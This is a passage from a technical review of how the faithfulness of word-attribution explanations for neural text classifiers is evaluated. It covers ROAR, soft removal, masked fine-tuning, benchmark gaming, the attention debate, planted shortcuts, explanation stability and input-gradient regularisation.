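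ROAR can miss a faithful explanation when a text contains the same evidence twice. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." If a model relies entirely on "great", an explanation that highlights "great" is correct, but a model retrained without that word can use "liked" and do just as well. Their Recursive ROAR recomputes the scores with each retrained model before masking the next 10%, so it masks "liked" next. They tested it on artificial data with 16 features, four of which carried the same useful signal. Recursive ROAR matched the ideal order of removal, unlike plain ROAR.

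They summarise the outcome in one number, the relative area between curves (RACU). Let $p(s)$ be the model's performance when a share $s$ of the tokens is masked in order of their scores, and $b(s)$ its performance when the same share is masked at random. Then

$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\int_0^1 [\,b(s) - p(s)\,]\, ds}{\int_0^1 [\,b(s) - b(1)\,]\, ds}.$$

Scores no better than random get 0%. Scores get 100% if performance drops at once to the level of a fully masked text.

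No attribution method did best in every case. On sentence pairs, integrated gradients scored 56.7% with RoBERTa but −13.9%, which is worse than random, with a recurrent network. On one artificial question-answering task with RoBERTa, integrated gradients scored −27.9% and the plain gradient scored 34.0%, although both figures had large uncertainty. Integrated gradients took about 50 times as much computation as the plain gradient, and Madsen, Meade and colleagues conclude that the extra computation is rarely worthwhile.

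Retraining has a side effect that Madsen, Meade and colleagues call class leakage. Because the scores explain the correct label, masking the highest-scoring words may remove "bad" from negative reviews but leave it in positive ones. The retrained model can then learn that "bad" indicates a positive review, and its performance may rise as more words are masked. They argue that leakage can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more.

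The more basic limitation is that ROAR measures a series of newly trained models. Its result describes an architecture on a task, so it is little help in explaining the decisions of one particular classifier. This matters less when comparing two training procedures, since one could retrain with each procedure. But that would take about ten training runs for every combination of procedure, attribution method and random seed, and it would not remove class leakage.

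### Removing words in proportion to their scores

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, keep the original classifier and soften the deletion. Instead of removing a token completely, they set a random selection of the numbers in its embedding to zero:

$$e'_{ij} = e_{ij}\, m_{ij}, \qquad m_{ij} = 1 \text{ with probability } q_i, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

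For a token with score $a_i$ between 0 and 1, the soft sufficiency test uses $q_i = a_i$ and the soft comprehensiveness test uses $q_i = 1 - a_i$. A BERT token with a score of 0.9 keeps about 691 of its 768 numbers in the sufficiency test and about 77 in the comprehensiveness test. The resulting probabilities go into the normalised formulas as before. Soft removal uses all the scores, whereas the ordinary measures give the same result to any two methods that choose the same top words.

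To test whether this is an improvement, Zhao and Aletras compared real attribution scores with random scores for the same text, using five attribution methods and four datasets. They counted how often each measure ranked the real scores as more faithful.

| Measure | Ordinary removal | Soft removal |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised comprehensiveness | 0.394 | 0.529 |
| Normalised sufficiency | 0.349 | 0.462 |

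The soft versions are clearly better, but only one of the four figures, 0.529, is above the 0.5 that a coin toss would give. Ties may explain part of this. The formulas treat any rise in probability as zero change, so real and random scores can come out equal, and a tie doesn't count as a win for the real scores. Even so, 0.529 is only slightly above 0.5 for a measure meant to distinguish an explanation from noise.

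Soft removal also may not solve the problem of strange inputs, because an embedding with half its numbers set to zero doesn't correspond to any word. Zhao and Aletras compare soft removal to dropout, which zeroes numbers at random during training, but dropout usually zeroes a much smaller share.

A method could also get perfect marks on both the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests by giving every word a score of 1, which doesn't distinguish any word from any other. The sufficiency test would then keep the whole text, and the comprehensiveness test would erase all of it. Rescaling the word scores to a fixed total would prevent this, but the results would then depend on how the scores were rescaled.

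### Fine-tuning on masked text

The remaining option is to train the classifier on masked texts as well as ordinary ones. Hase and colleagues add a second copy of every example to each training batch. The copy keeps the correct label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by 0.7 points on average but raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points.

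Training the model on inputs with words removed also made many explanations look worse. In Hase and colleagues' main results, LIME's comprehensiveness fell on all five datasets, for instance from 52.0 to 36.3 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. They take such changes as a sign that unfamiliar inputs had inflated the earlier scores, because it is easier to push a model's confidence to an extreme on inputs it was not trained to handle. The scores could also have fallen because training the model to answer from the remaining words taught it to use back-up evidence, so that deleting its main evidence really did matter less. The experiment cannot separate these two causes, because the training changed both the model and the test.

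Madsen, Reddy and Chandar use a similar method. They leave half of each batch unmasked and, in the other half, mask a randomly chosen share of each text, from 0% to 100%. They tested this with two sizes of RoBERTa on 16 datasets and found no loss of accuracy overall, although the larger model sometimes failed to learn two artificial tasks.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar then tested whether the masked texts had become familiar to the model. They recorded the typical range of the network's internal values on masked validation texts, then calculated how improbable the internal values were on test texts masked according to each attribution method. Many sets of masked texts failed this check after ordinary fine-tuning, but they consistently passed after masked fine-tuning, except on a few datasets when every token was masked. As the researchers acknowledge, passing means only that the check found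 no difference.

Their faithfulness test is Recursive ROAR without the retraining. On film-review sentences, the plain gradient got a RACU of 40.4%, compared with 26.1% under Recursive ROAR. Signed occlusion got 171.3%. A signed method can get more than 100% because it first removes the words that favour the correct class, which pushes the model towards the wrong one. Occlusion had an advantage because it computes its scores by masking words, and the test also masks them.

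These numbers do not establish that masked fine-tuning makes explanations more faithful. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar did not compare it with ordinary fine-tuning, because they consider the test invalid for a model not trained on masked text. The comparison with Recursive ROAR involves different models, and class leakage may have lowered the Recursive ROAR figures. The clearer advantage is practical, since a developer who deploys the model fine-tuned on masked text can run the test on that same model. The result does not apply to a classifier already in use that was fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

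### Raising the scores without better explanations

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that a model can get far better faithfulness scores while its predictions and explanations on ordinary texts stay the same. (Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it.) They took a trained classifier and an attribution method, and defined the explanation as the 10% of tokens with the highest attribution scores. They then trained a second BERT model to recognise whether its input was a full text, an explanation on its own, or a text with its explanation removed. For the last two, it also had to identify the class that the explanation supported.

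This detector decides how the combined system answers:

- For a full text, the system passes on the original classifier's answer.
- For an explanation that supports class $y$, it gives $y$ a probability of 1.
- For a text without the explanation for $y$, it gives $y$ a probability of 0.

If the detector makes no mistakes, both scores are as high as the classifier's confidence on full texts allows. Hsia and colleagues reverse sufficiency so that higher is better, and the sum of the two measures is then

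$$[\,p(\hat{y} \mid r) - p(\hat{y} \mid x)\,] + [\,p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x \setminus r)\,] = p(\hat{y} \mid r) - p(\hat{y} \mid x \setminus r),$$

which cannot exceed 1. The table shows some of the results. MultiRC is a reading-comprehension dataset, and F1 measures how well the system classifies full texts.

| Dataset and explanation | F1 before → after | Comprehensiveness before → after | Sufficiency before → after |
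|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, attention | 92.4 → 92.4 | 0.18 → 0.89 | −0.11 → −0.09 |
| Film reviews, LIME | 92.4 → 92.4 | 0.38 → 0.82 | −0.01 → 0.00 |
| BoolQ, integrated gradients | 58.4 → 58.4 | 0.03 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.25 |
| BoolQ, LIME | 58.4 → 58.4 | 0.09 → 0.73 | 0.08 → 0.26 |
| MultiRC, random | 71.4 → 71.4 | 0.10 → 0.75 | −0.39 → −0.29 |

LIME's sum on BoolQ rounded to the maximum of 1.00. With the detector, random highlights on MultiRC had a comprehensiveness of 0.75, more than twice the 0.31 that LIME scored there without it. The paper prints identical figures for random highlights on film reviews and on BoolQ, so one set is probably a copying error, but MultiRC and a fact-checking dataset show the same pattern. The detectors were right between 77.5% and 99.8% of the time. F1 fell by up to 1.5 points in a few cases, presumably because the detector misclassified some full texts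 as altered.

Such a system shows that comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend heavily on how a model treats altered texts, and a model's accuracy on full texts puts almost no constraint on that. The system is useful only as a demonstration, and it does not show that ordinary classifiers behave as it does.

Training on masked texts does not close this gap, since the detector had also been trained on altered texts. Hsia and colleagues also defeated EVAL-X, a test that uses a separate model trained on randomly masked texts. An explanation passes if this evaluator can recover the correct label from the highlighted words with little loss of accuracy. Hsia and colleagues took the classifier's predicted label and highlighted the review's words that were most typical of that label in the training data, without looking at how the classifier had reached its answer. The evaluator was right 83.7% of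 the time with ten highlighted words and 91.7% with 50, compared with the classifier's 92.5% on full reviews. Both results were within the 10% drop they allowed for a pass.

Improved faithfulness scores therefore need extra scrutiny when a classifier was trained on masked text, because it could have learned to process masked texts differently from full ones. The risk depends on what the training rewards. Random masking with the correct label, as in the two recipes above, does not directly reward higher faithfulness scores, and many scores got worse in the experiments of Hase and colleagues. The risk is much greater if a method uses attribution scores to choose which words to mask, then rewards confident predictions from the rationale or uncertain predictions from the remaining words. This is almost the same as training on sufficiency and comprehensiveness, so the scores could rise even if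 the attributions for full texts were no more accurate than before.

Comparing the new scores with those of random attribution on the same retrained model is useful but would not catch every misleading score. A model that learned to respond to the words one method masks might respond much less to randomly masked words, and the method would then seem far better than random attribution. A more independent check is to plant a known clue in the training data and see whether the attribution method scores it highly.

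## How do attribution scores fail on ordinary text classifiers?

Attribution scores can mislead even when nobody has trained the classifier to distort them. Scores based on gradients, deletions and attention weights have different weaknesses, and scores can also change when someone retrains the model or edits a few words. Most of the experiments used recurrent networks such as the LSTM, or BERT and its relatives. These models date from 2019 or earlier and are much smaller than current language models.

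### Saturated gradients

Saturation gave "superb" the smallest gradient in the three-word review, although it mattered most. The final step from the score $z$ to the probability $F$ can saturate too. For a classifier with two classes, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial e_{ij}} = F(1-F)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial e_{ij}},$$

so every gradient shrinks towards zero as the classifier approaches certainty. Suppose a classifier adds 2 to $z$ for each word of praise and ignores all other words:

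| Words of praise | $F$ | $F(1-F)$ | Drop in $F$ if one is deleted | Drop in $z$ if one is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 0.381 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.101 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.016 | 2 |

This kind of saturation distorts comparisons between texts, since the same word gets a lower score when the classifier is more confident. It doesn't change the ranking of words within a text, because $F(1-F)$ is the same for all of them. Explaining $z$ instead of $F$ avoids the distortion. Saturation inside the network is more serious because it can flatten the gradient of one word and not another, as it did with "superb", which changes the ranking.

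A gradient also describes only the effect of a very small change. When the text contains three words of praise, extrapolating linearly from the gradient predicts that deleting all three would lower $F$ by about 0.015, but the actual drop is 0.498.

### Repeated evidence and nonsensical remnants

Occlusion misses repeated evidence, as the "or" example showed, and saturation at the output has a similar effect. In the table, each of the three words of praise gets a score of only 0.016, although together they raise the predicted probability from about 0.5 to nearly 1. Long film reviews tend to repeat their verdict, so such cases are probably common.

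Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly removed the word with the lowest score for as long as the prediction stayed the same. They scored words by input times gradient, which picked the same words for removal as occlusion did. One of their models read a premise and a hypothesis and decided whether the hypothesis followed from the premise, contradicted it or did neither. They shortened only the hypothesis, to 1.5 words on average. One hypothesis, "Two man is dancing on the street", shrank to "dancing", and the model still predicted a contradiction, with a confidence of 0.71, down from 0.98.

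Crowd workers could not do the same. When the hypothesis followed from the premise, their accuracy fell from 76.4% on the full texts to 27.7% on the shortened ones. When asked to choose between a shortened hypothesis and one with words removed at random, they picked each about half the time.

Feng and colleagues blame the models more than the scores. Ordinary training doesn't teach a model to be unsure about meaningless text, so its confidence can stay high after the evidence is removed. In a reading-comprehension example, the question was where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the passage gave the practice grounds of two teams. A reader would need the word "Broncos" to know which team was meant, yet it had the lowest score in the question. That score was correct about the model, which gave the same answer without the word.

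However, the scores themselves can change completely after a harmless deletion. In another question, "advertisement" had the highest occlusion score at one step and the lowest at the next, although the only word removed in between was the least important one. A ranking calculated on the full text is therefore a poor guide to which words will matter once several are gone.

Feng and colleagues tried to correct the overconfidence by fine-tuning the models to be uncertain about shortened texts. The average length of the shortened hypothesis rose only from 1.5 to 2.2 words, while accuracy on full texts stayed at 85.7%. Their models predate BERT. Of their tasks, only the one with a premise and a hypothesis is text classification.

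### The dispute over attention

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights, which can be read without computing gradients or deleting words, explain predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if they do, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both ideas, mainly on LSTMs with an attention layer.

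Jain and Wallace measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of words in the same order and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The average $\tau$ between attention and gradients was 0.35 to 0.47 on most of the classification tasks, but only about 0.1 on newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball. Attention agreed with occlusion about as weakly. Gradients and occlusion agreed better, by more than 0.2 on average. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the agreement between attention and gradients rose to between 0.65 and 0.81 on the classification tasks. This suggests that much of the disagreement arises because the LSTM mixes information from neighbouring words before the model applies attention.

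Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and left the rest of the model alone. In a negative film review, the model put most weight on "waste". They found other weights that emphasised "was" and gave the same output, a 0.01 probability of "positive". Randomly shuffling this review's weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept Jain and Wallace's results on agreement but object to their altered attention weights. A trained part of the model calculates these weights, but Jain and Wallace replaced them separately for each text without showing that any trained model would produce the replacements. An average film review in this data has 179 tokens, so it is easy to find another set of 179 weights that gives the same single output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can be one explanation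 of a prediction without being the only one.

They ran their own tests, again on LSTMs. In one, they forced the model to give every word equal attention. In another, they took the attention weights from an LSTM and used them in a simpler model that sees each word without its neighbours. They also trained complete LSTMs to make nearly the same predictions as the original while keeping their attention weights as different from the original's as possible, then used these adversarial weights in the simpler model. The table gives the F1 scores.

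| Model and source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple model, equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple model, learned | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple model, from the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple model, from the adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

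On two further tasks, both with news texts, equal attention lowered F1 by less than 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter exclude these tasks because we can learn little about whether attention explains anything from a model that does not need it. One of the two tasks is the hockey and baseball task, where Jain and Wallace found the weakest agreement.

The simple model does better with the original LSTM's weights than with its own, so the original weights are not arbitrary. This shows that the LSTM's attention picks out words that are useful for the task, but not that the LSTM relied on them. The anaemia results are also a problem for Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument, because there the adversarial weights work as well as the original ones.

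Serrano and Smith tested attention more directly in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019). They erased vectors that the attention layer receives and checked whether those with large weights mattered most to the decision. They found that attention is only a noisy guide to the importance of these vectors. It should be an even worse guide to the importance of words, because each vector mixes information from several words. The earlier experiment with surgeons' biographies showed that a model can also learn to rely on evidence that gets little attention weight.

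In *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), Bastings and Filippova ask why anyone who wants faithful word scores would use attention when other attribution methods exist for that purpose. Their point seems right to me in practice, at least for the recurrent networks in these experiments, though Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the original argument against attention went too far. According to the survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), the debate is unlikely to end soon.

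### Planted shortcuts

The other methods have problems too, and the best way to compare them is to use a classifier whose evidence is known. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, created such classifiers by planting shortcuts in three datasets: sentences from film reviews, full film reviews and Wikipedia comments that may be toxic. They invented new tokens, inserted them into copies of real texts and let the tokens determine the label. They used three kinds of shortcut:

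- **Single token.** One token means class 0 and another means class 1.
- **Token in context.** The token determines the label only if a further special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair.** Both tokens are present, and their order determines the label.

The altered texts made each dataset 20% larger. BERT and LSTM models trained on the enlarged datasets got at least 99.7% of new shortcut texts right, while models trained on the original data got 50%. The models trained on the enlarged datasets must therefore have used the planted tokens. Bastings and colleagues then measured precision, the share of the shortcut's tokens that a method ranks at the top (the top one for the single-token shortcut, the top two for the others). The table shows precision on full film reviews for the single token, the token in context and the ordered pair, in that order.

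| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (L2) | 0.99, 0.87, 0.96 | 1.00, 0.50, 0.52 |
| Gradient (mean) | 0.41, 0.38, 0.41 | 0.25, 0.27, 0.20 |
| Input × gradient (sum) | 0.59, 0.35, 0.50 | 1.00, 0.35, 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients, special-token baseline | 0.99, 0.62, 0.61 | 1.00, 0.71, 0.79 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.99, 0.77, 0.71 | 1.00, 0.66, 0.80 |

For BERT, the plain gradient with the L2 norm did best, with a precision of at least 0.87 on all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. For the LSTM, the same method was often poor on two-token shortcuts, where always finding one token and missing the other gives a precision of 0.5. A method that works on single-token shortcuts can therefore fail on two-token ones, even with the same model and dataset.

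The mean and the sum did badly on BERT, and BERT's design suggests why. Just after the embedding layer, BERT normalises each token's vector by subtracting the average of its 768 numbers and dividing by their standard deviation. Adding a constant to all 768 numbers therefore changes nothing, and neither does multiplying them all by a positive constant. If one takes the gradients before this step, it follows that, apart from a tiny correction,

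$$\sum_j g_{ij} = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_j e_{ij}\, g_{ij} = 0.$$

Both totals would then be little more than rounding error, but the L2 norm would be unaffected. Bastings and colleagues do not give this explanation, but it fits another of their results. On BERT, integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros had exactly the same precision as input times gradient, with either 100 or 1,000 steps. A path to zero only rescales each vector, and the normalisation cancels the rescaling. Using BERT's mask token as the baseline changes the vector's direction, and this raised the precision of integrated gradients on full reviews from 0.59 to 0.99 for the single token. Checking whether the scores add up to the change in output, as Sundararajan and colleagues advise, should reveal the problem.

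The choice between $z$ and the probability as the output also affected integrated gradients. The factor $F(1-F)$ varies along the path from the baseline, so with probabilities the method gives most weight to the points where the classifier is undecided. With the mask baseline, precision on the single token in toxic comments was 0.69 for $z$ and 0.27 for the probability. The choice made no difference for the plain gradient, as expected, because all the words share the same factor.

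These results come from one training run per model. The shortcuts are also easier to find than most real evidence, because one or two tokens completely determine the label. So although missing them is clearly a failure, a method that finds them might still do badly on a review where the evidence is spread over twenty words.

### Why the rankings of methods disagree

Atanasova and colleagues ran their masking test on BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network. Gradient methods were the most faithful overall, ahead of LIME, occlusion and Shapley sampling. The study's combined scores are less useful for judging faithfulness because they average it with other properties, such as agreement with human highlights.

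Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) ranked the methods differently in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*. They replaced tokens with an "unknown" token in order of their attribution scores until the prediction changed. For BERT on film reviews, the prediction changed after they replaced 10% of the tokens using SHAP scores, 39% using integrated gradients, 46% using the plain gradient and 58% using random scores.

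SHAP may have had an advantage, since it calculates its scores by removing tokens, much as the test does. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, showed how large this effect can be. They compared three attribution methods on a BERT classifier of film-review sentences. One is occlusion by deletion. Another, Marg, is the version of occlusion that averages over likely replacement words. The third, HEDGE, scores groups of words by replacing the rest of the sentence with padding. Ju and colleagues then calculated AOPC (higher is better) with three ways of altering the text:

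| Method | Delete top words | Replace top words with likely ones | Pad unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | **0.541** | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | **0.391** | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | **0.978** |

Each method scores best on the test that most resembles its own calculation. Ju and colleagues conclude that such tests measure how similar two attribution methods are, and should not be used to rank them by faithfulness. I think this goes too far, because a deletion test is appropriate when a user wants to know what happens when words are removed, and occlusion's top rank on that test is then legitimate. But a method's rank does depend on the question, so a general claim that one method is the most faithful needs support from several kinds of test. Planted shortcuts are especially useful here because they do not require deleting anything.

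### New seeds and untrained models

Zafar and colleagues also tested whether explanations stay similar when a model is retrained. They used BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each on four datasets, and trained every model twice. Both runs started with the same pretrained weights in the encoder but different random weights in the layers on top of it. The two versions agreed on the vast majority of predictions. For the texts on which they agreed, Zafar and colleagues compared the top-scoring 25% of tokens using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either.

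They also compared the first version with an "untrained" model, made by replacing its top layers with random ones. The table gives the average similarity over the 16 combinations of model and dataset. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the input.

| Method | Two trained models | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
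| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

Two random selections would have a similarity of about 14%. A similarity of 68% means the two sets share roughly 81% of their tokens. The gradient's explanations are therefore far from random, but about one highlighted token in five changes with the seed. A customer refused a loan could get different reasons from two models that make the same decision.

The results in the last column are more surprising, since the gradient's explanations of the first model overlap as much with those of an "untrained" model as with those of a second trained one. However, Zafar and colleagues randomised only the top layers of the "untrained" model and kept the first model's encoder, whereas the second trained model was trained separately. If the encoder responds strongly to a word, the gradient for that word may be large whatever the top layers do with the result. The overlap suggests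 that the L2 norm of the gradient depends mostly on the encoder and hardly on how the top layers use its output. That is a weakness in an explanation of a particular decision, though a smaller one than ignoring training altogether.

In a further test, every method beat random scores even on the untrained model, meaning that fewer tokens had to be removed before the prediction changed. Zafar and colleagues count this as a failure of the methods, but it is better read as a limitation of the test. Some words affect the output more than others even when a model's top layers are random, and a faithful method should find those words. A method can therefore beat random scores without revealing anything the model learned from its data. Zafar and colleagues accordingly recommend reporting the results for an untrained model as a baseline.

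### Small edits

Slight edits to the text can also change an explanation, even when the model stays the same. In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) looked for edits that leave the predicted class unchanged but alter the explanation as much as possible. They tested gradients, integrated gradients and attention on five datasets and six kinds of model, including BERT and RoBERTa, and all of them were vulnerable. In one news item about an American air base in Romania, a few substitutions lowered the probability of the correct class only from 0.99 to 0.97, but the integrated-gradients scores before and after the edit were almost uncorrelated (−0.07).

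Ju and colleagues describe a similar study by Sinha and colleagues, who changed fewer than 10% of the words on average. The rank correlation between the old and new explanations fell by more than 20% for both integrated gradients and LIME.

Both studies searched for damaging edits, so their results show how much explanations can change, not how much they vary under ordinary rewording. Some of the edits also change the text's meaning. In the news item, "Clinton" replaced "Rumsfeld", which could easily change which words a classifier relies on. But explanations can be unstable even without a deliberate search. Feng and colleagues saw them shift after removing only the least important word.

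### Does an unstable explanation have to be unfaithful?

Ivankay and colleagues take such changes as evidence of unfaithfulness because they assume that similar decisions on similar inputs come from similar reasoning. Ju and colleagues call this assumption a logic trap, because the same prediction is weak evidence of the same reasoning. With two classes, even a model that guesses at random gives the same answer twice half the time.

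Ju and colleagues showed that a model's reasoning can change while its prediction stays the same. They trained a two-part model so that they could see its evidence without using an attribution method. The first part selects about 20% of the words in a sentence, and the second classifies the sentence using only those words. The model classified 85.6% of film-review sentences correctly. Ju and colleagues then searched for edits that preserved the meaning and the prediction but changed the selection. By altering 10% of the words, they could make the model select entirely different words for 31.8% of the sentences, counting synonyms as the same word. A faithful explanation would have to change completely in those cases. When they altered 20% of the words, they could do this for 50.5% of the sentences.

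This shows that a small edit can change a model's evidence without changing its prediction, but not how often this happens in an ordinary classifier. A model that must choose a few words and discard the rest may switch abruptly between words, whereas BERT would shift its reliance gradually. The sentences are also short, at around 20 tokens, so the model selects only about four words. Only a few of the selected words need to change for the selections before and after the edit to have no overlap.

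The same argument applies to retraining. Two models trained with different seeds may learn to use different words, especially when a review contains several words that point to the same class. Zafar and colleagues mention this redundancy as a possible cause of their results. If one model relies on "superb" and the other on "wonderful", faithful explanations of the two models should differ.

One can separate the two possibilities by measuring how each model responds to deletions. Suppose models A and B give a word the scores $a_A$ and $a_B$, and deleting it lowers their outputs by $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$. If both scores are faithful to within a tolerance $\xi$, so that each differs from the actual drop by at most $\xi$, then

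$$|\Delta_A - \Delta_B| \ge |a_A - a_B| - 2\xi.$$

With scores of 0.40 and 0.10 and a tolerance of 0.05, the actual drops must differ by at least 0.20 if both scores are faithful. If deleting the word has the same effect on both models, at least one score is unfaithful for this kind of deletion. If the effects differ by 0.30, the disagreement between the scores may be correct. The same check works for one model on a text before and after an edit, provided the word appears in both versions.

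Atanasova and colleagues instead test whether two models' explanations of a text are more similar when their internal activations are more similar. This is better than assuming that equal predictions mean equal reasoning, although similar activations are also only a rough sign of similar reasoning. On this test, LIME and the gradient methods did comparatively well, and occlusion did best on LSTMs.

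Stability does not establish faithfulness either. A method that always gives the first word of a text the highest score, the second word the next highest, and so on, would be perfectly stable even though its scores do not depend on the model. It would give identical explanations for any two seeds, and replacing words with synonyms would not change the scores.

Ju and colleagues suggest testing attribution methods on models that are more robust to small edits, for instance after adversarial training. If a model processes similar texts in similar ways, explanations that differ between those texts are more likely to be wrong. But such training changes the model, so explanations could become more stable because the model is more stable, even if the attribution method is no more accurate.

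## How does input-gradient regularisation change a model's explanations?

Input-gradient regularisation adds a penalty on the input gradient to the training loss, so that small changes to a text's embeddings hardly affect the loss. The plain gradient method uses this gradient as its explanation, so the penalty can change those explanations directly, but it is much less certain that the penalty makes them more faithful.

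### The penalty and its cost

Input-gradient regularisation is older than modern deep learning. In *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, Drucker and Le Cun (1992) added a term to the training error that depends on the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. They wanted networks to do better on new data, and reasoned that a small change to an input should not change the output. They had already tried this on character recognition in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition* (1991), and neither paper was about explanations.

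Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, revived the method for image classifiers. With embeddings as the input, their loss becomes

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda \sum_i \lVert \nabla_{e_i} L \rVert_2^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. When the model predicts the correct label, each term of the sum is the square of a token's plain-gradient score with the L2 norm, multiplied by a factor that all the tokens share. The penalty therefore limits the overall size of the scores but doesn't specify how to distribute them among the words. If every score halves, the penalty falls by three quarters and the ranking stays the same.

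Training repeats five steps:

1. Run the text through the model to get the loss $L$.
2. Backpropagate from the loss to the embeddings to get the gradient.
3. Square every number in the gradient, add up the squares, multiply by $\lambda$ and add the result to $L$.
4. Backpropagate again, from this total to the model's weights.
5. Move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the total.

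The second backward pass takes the most computation. The gradient from step 2 depends on the weights, so backpropagation must also differentiate through the calculation of that gradient, which requires second derivatives. In Ross and Doshi-Velez's experiments, each batch took slightly more than twice as long as in ordinary training, compared with almost three times as long for adversarial training. Their regularised models also seemed to need more batches to reach the same accuracy. After training, predictions and explanations take no more computation than they do for an ordinary model.

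### The link to adversarial training

The penalty is closely related to training on inputs altered to raise the loss. Suppose an adversary may add any change $\delta$ to the embeddings $e$, as long as its L2 norm is at most $\epsilon$. For small changes the loss is nearly a straight line:

$$L(e + \delta) \approx L(e) + \nabla L \cdot \delta.$$

The dot product is largest when $\delta$ points in the same direction as the gradient and is as long as the limit allows, so

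$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon} L(e + \delta) \approx L(e) + \epsilon \lVert \nabla L \rVert_2.$$

To first order, lowering the worst loss within the ball is the same as lowering the ordinary loss plus $\epsilon$ times the gradient's L2 norm. A short proof in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (2020) extends this to other limits on the adversary's changes. For example, if the adversary may change each number by at most $\epsilon$, the sum of the gradient's absolute values replaces the L2 norm.

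In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) show that training on an equal mix of original and altered inputs amounts to adding a penalty with weight $\epsilon/2$. In their image experiments, the first-order predictions closely matched the damage from attacks.

The formula contains the norm, while Ross and Doshi-Velez penalise its square. A result in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) covers both. Instead of limiting the size of $\delta$, one subtracts a cost $h(\delta)$ from the adversary's gain. The first-order worst case is then $L + h^*(\nabla L)$, where

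$$h^*(g) = \max_\delta \,[\, g \cdot \delta - h(\delta) \,].$$

Setting $h(\delta) = \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 / 4\lambda$ gives the squared penalty, $\lambda \lVert g \rVert_2^2$. Other choices of $h$ give other penalties, including some that favour a few large gradients over many small ones.

All of this concerns tiny shifts in the embeddings of the training texts, but replacing or deleting a word usually moves its embedding much further. The effect also may not carry over to new texts, which are mostly what users want explained. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a striking gap between gradient norms on training images and on test images, and suggest that gradient properties do not generalise well. *L 1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019), which penalises the gradients of the outputs instead of the loss, reports that a penalty at the training points alone was ineffective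 against adversarial examples, and that adding a penalty at nearby adversarial points gave better results.

### How confidence lowers the penalty

Logistic regression shows how the penalty can fall for an unhelpful reason. Let $z = w \cdot x$ be the score in favour of the true label and $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ its probability. The loss is $-\log p$, and

$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p)\,w, \qquad \lVert \nabla_x L \rVert_2 = (1-p)\,\lVert w \rVert_2.$$

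If $w$ has a norm of 2, the gradient norm is 0.8 for a text with $p = 0.6$ and 0.02 for a text with $p = 0.99$. The weights are the same in both cases, so the second text gets a smaller penalty only because the model is more confident about it.

Training can exploit this by making the weights larger. The table shows what happens to the text that starts at $p = 0.6$ when all the weights are multiplied by the same factor.

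| Factor | $p$ | Gradient norm of the loss | Gradient norm of the score $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 1.23 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 1.16 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 20 |
| 20 | 0.9997 | 0.01 | 40 |

In the last row the penalty has almost disappeared, although the score is 20 times as sensitive to the input as before. The direction of $w$ never changes, so the gradient ranks the features the same way in every row. For a single text, the penalty discourages larger weights when $p$ is below about 0.78 and encourages them when $p$ is above it.

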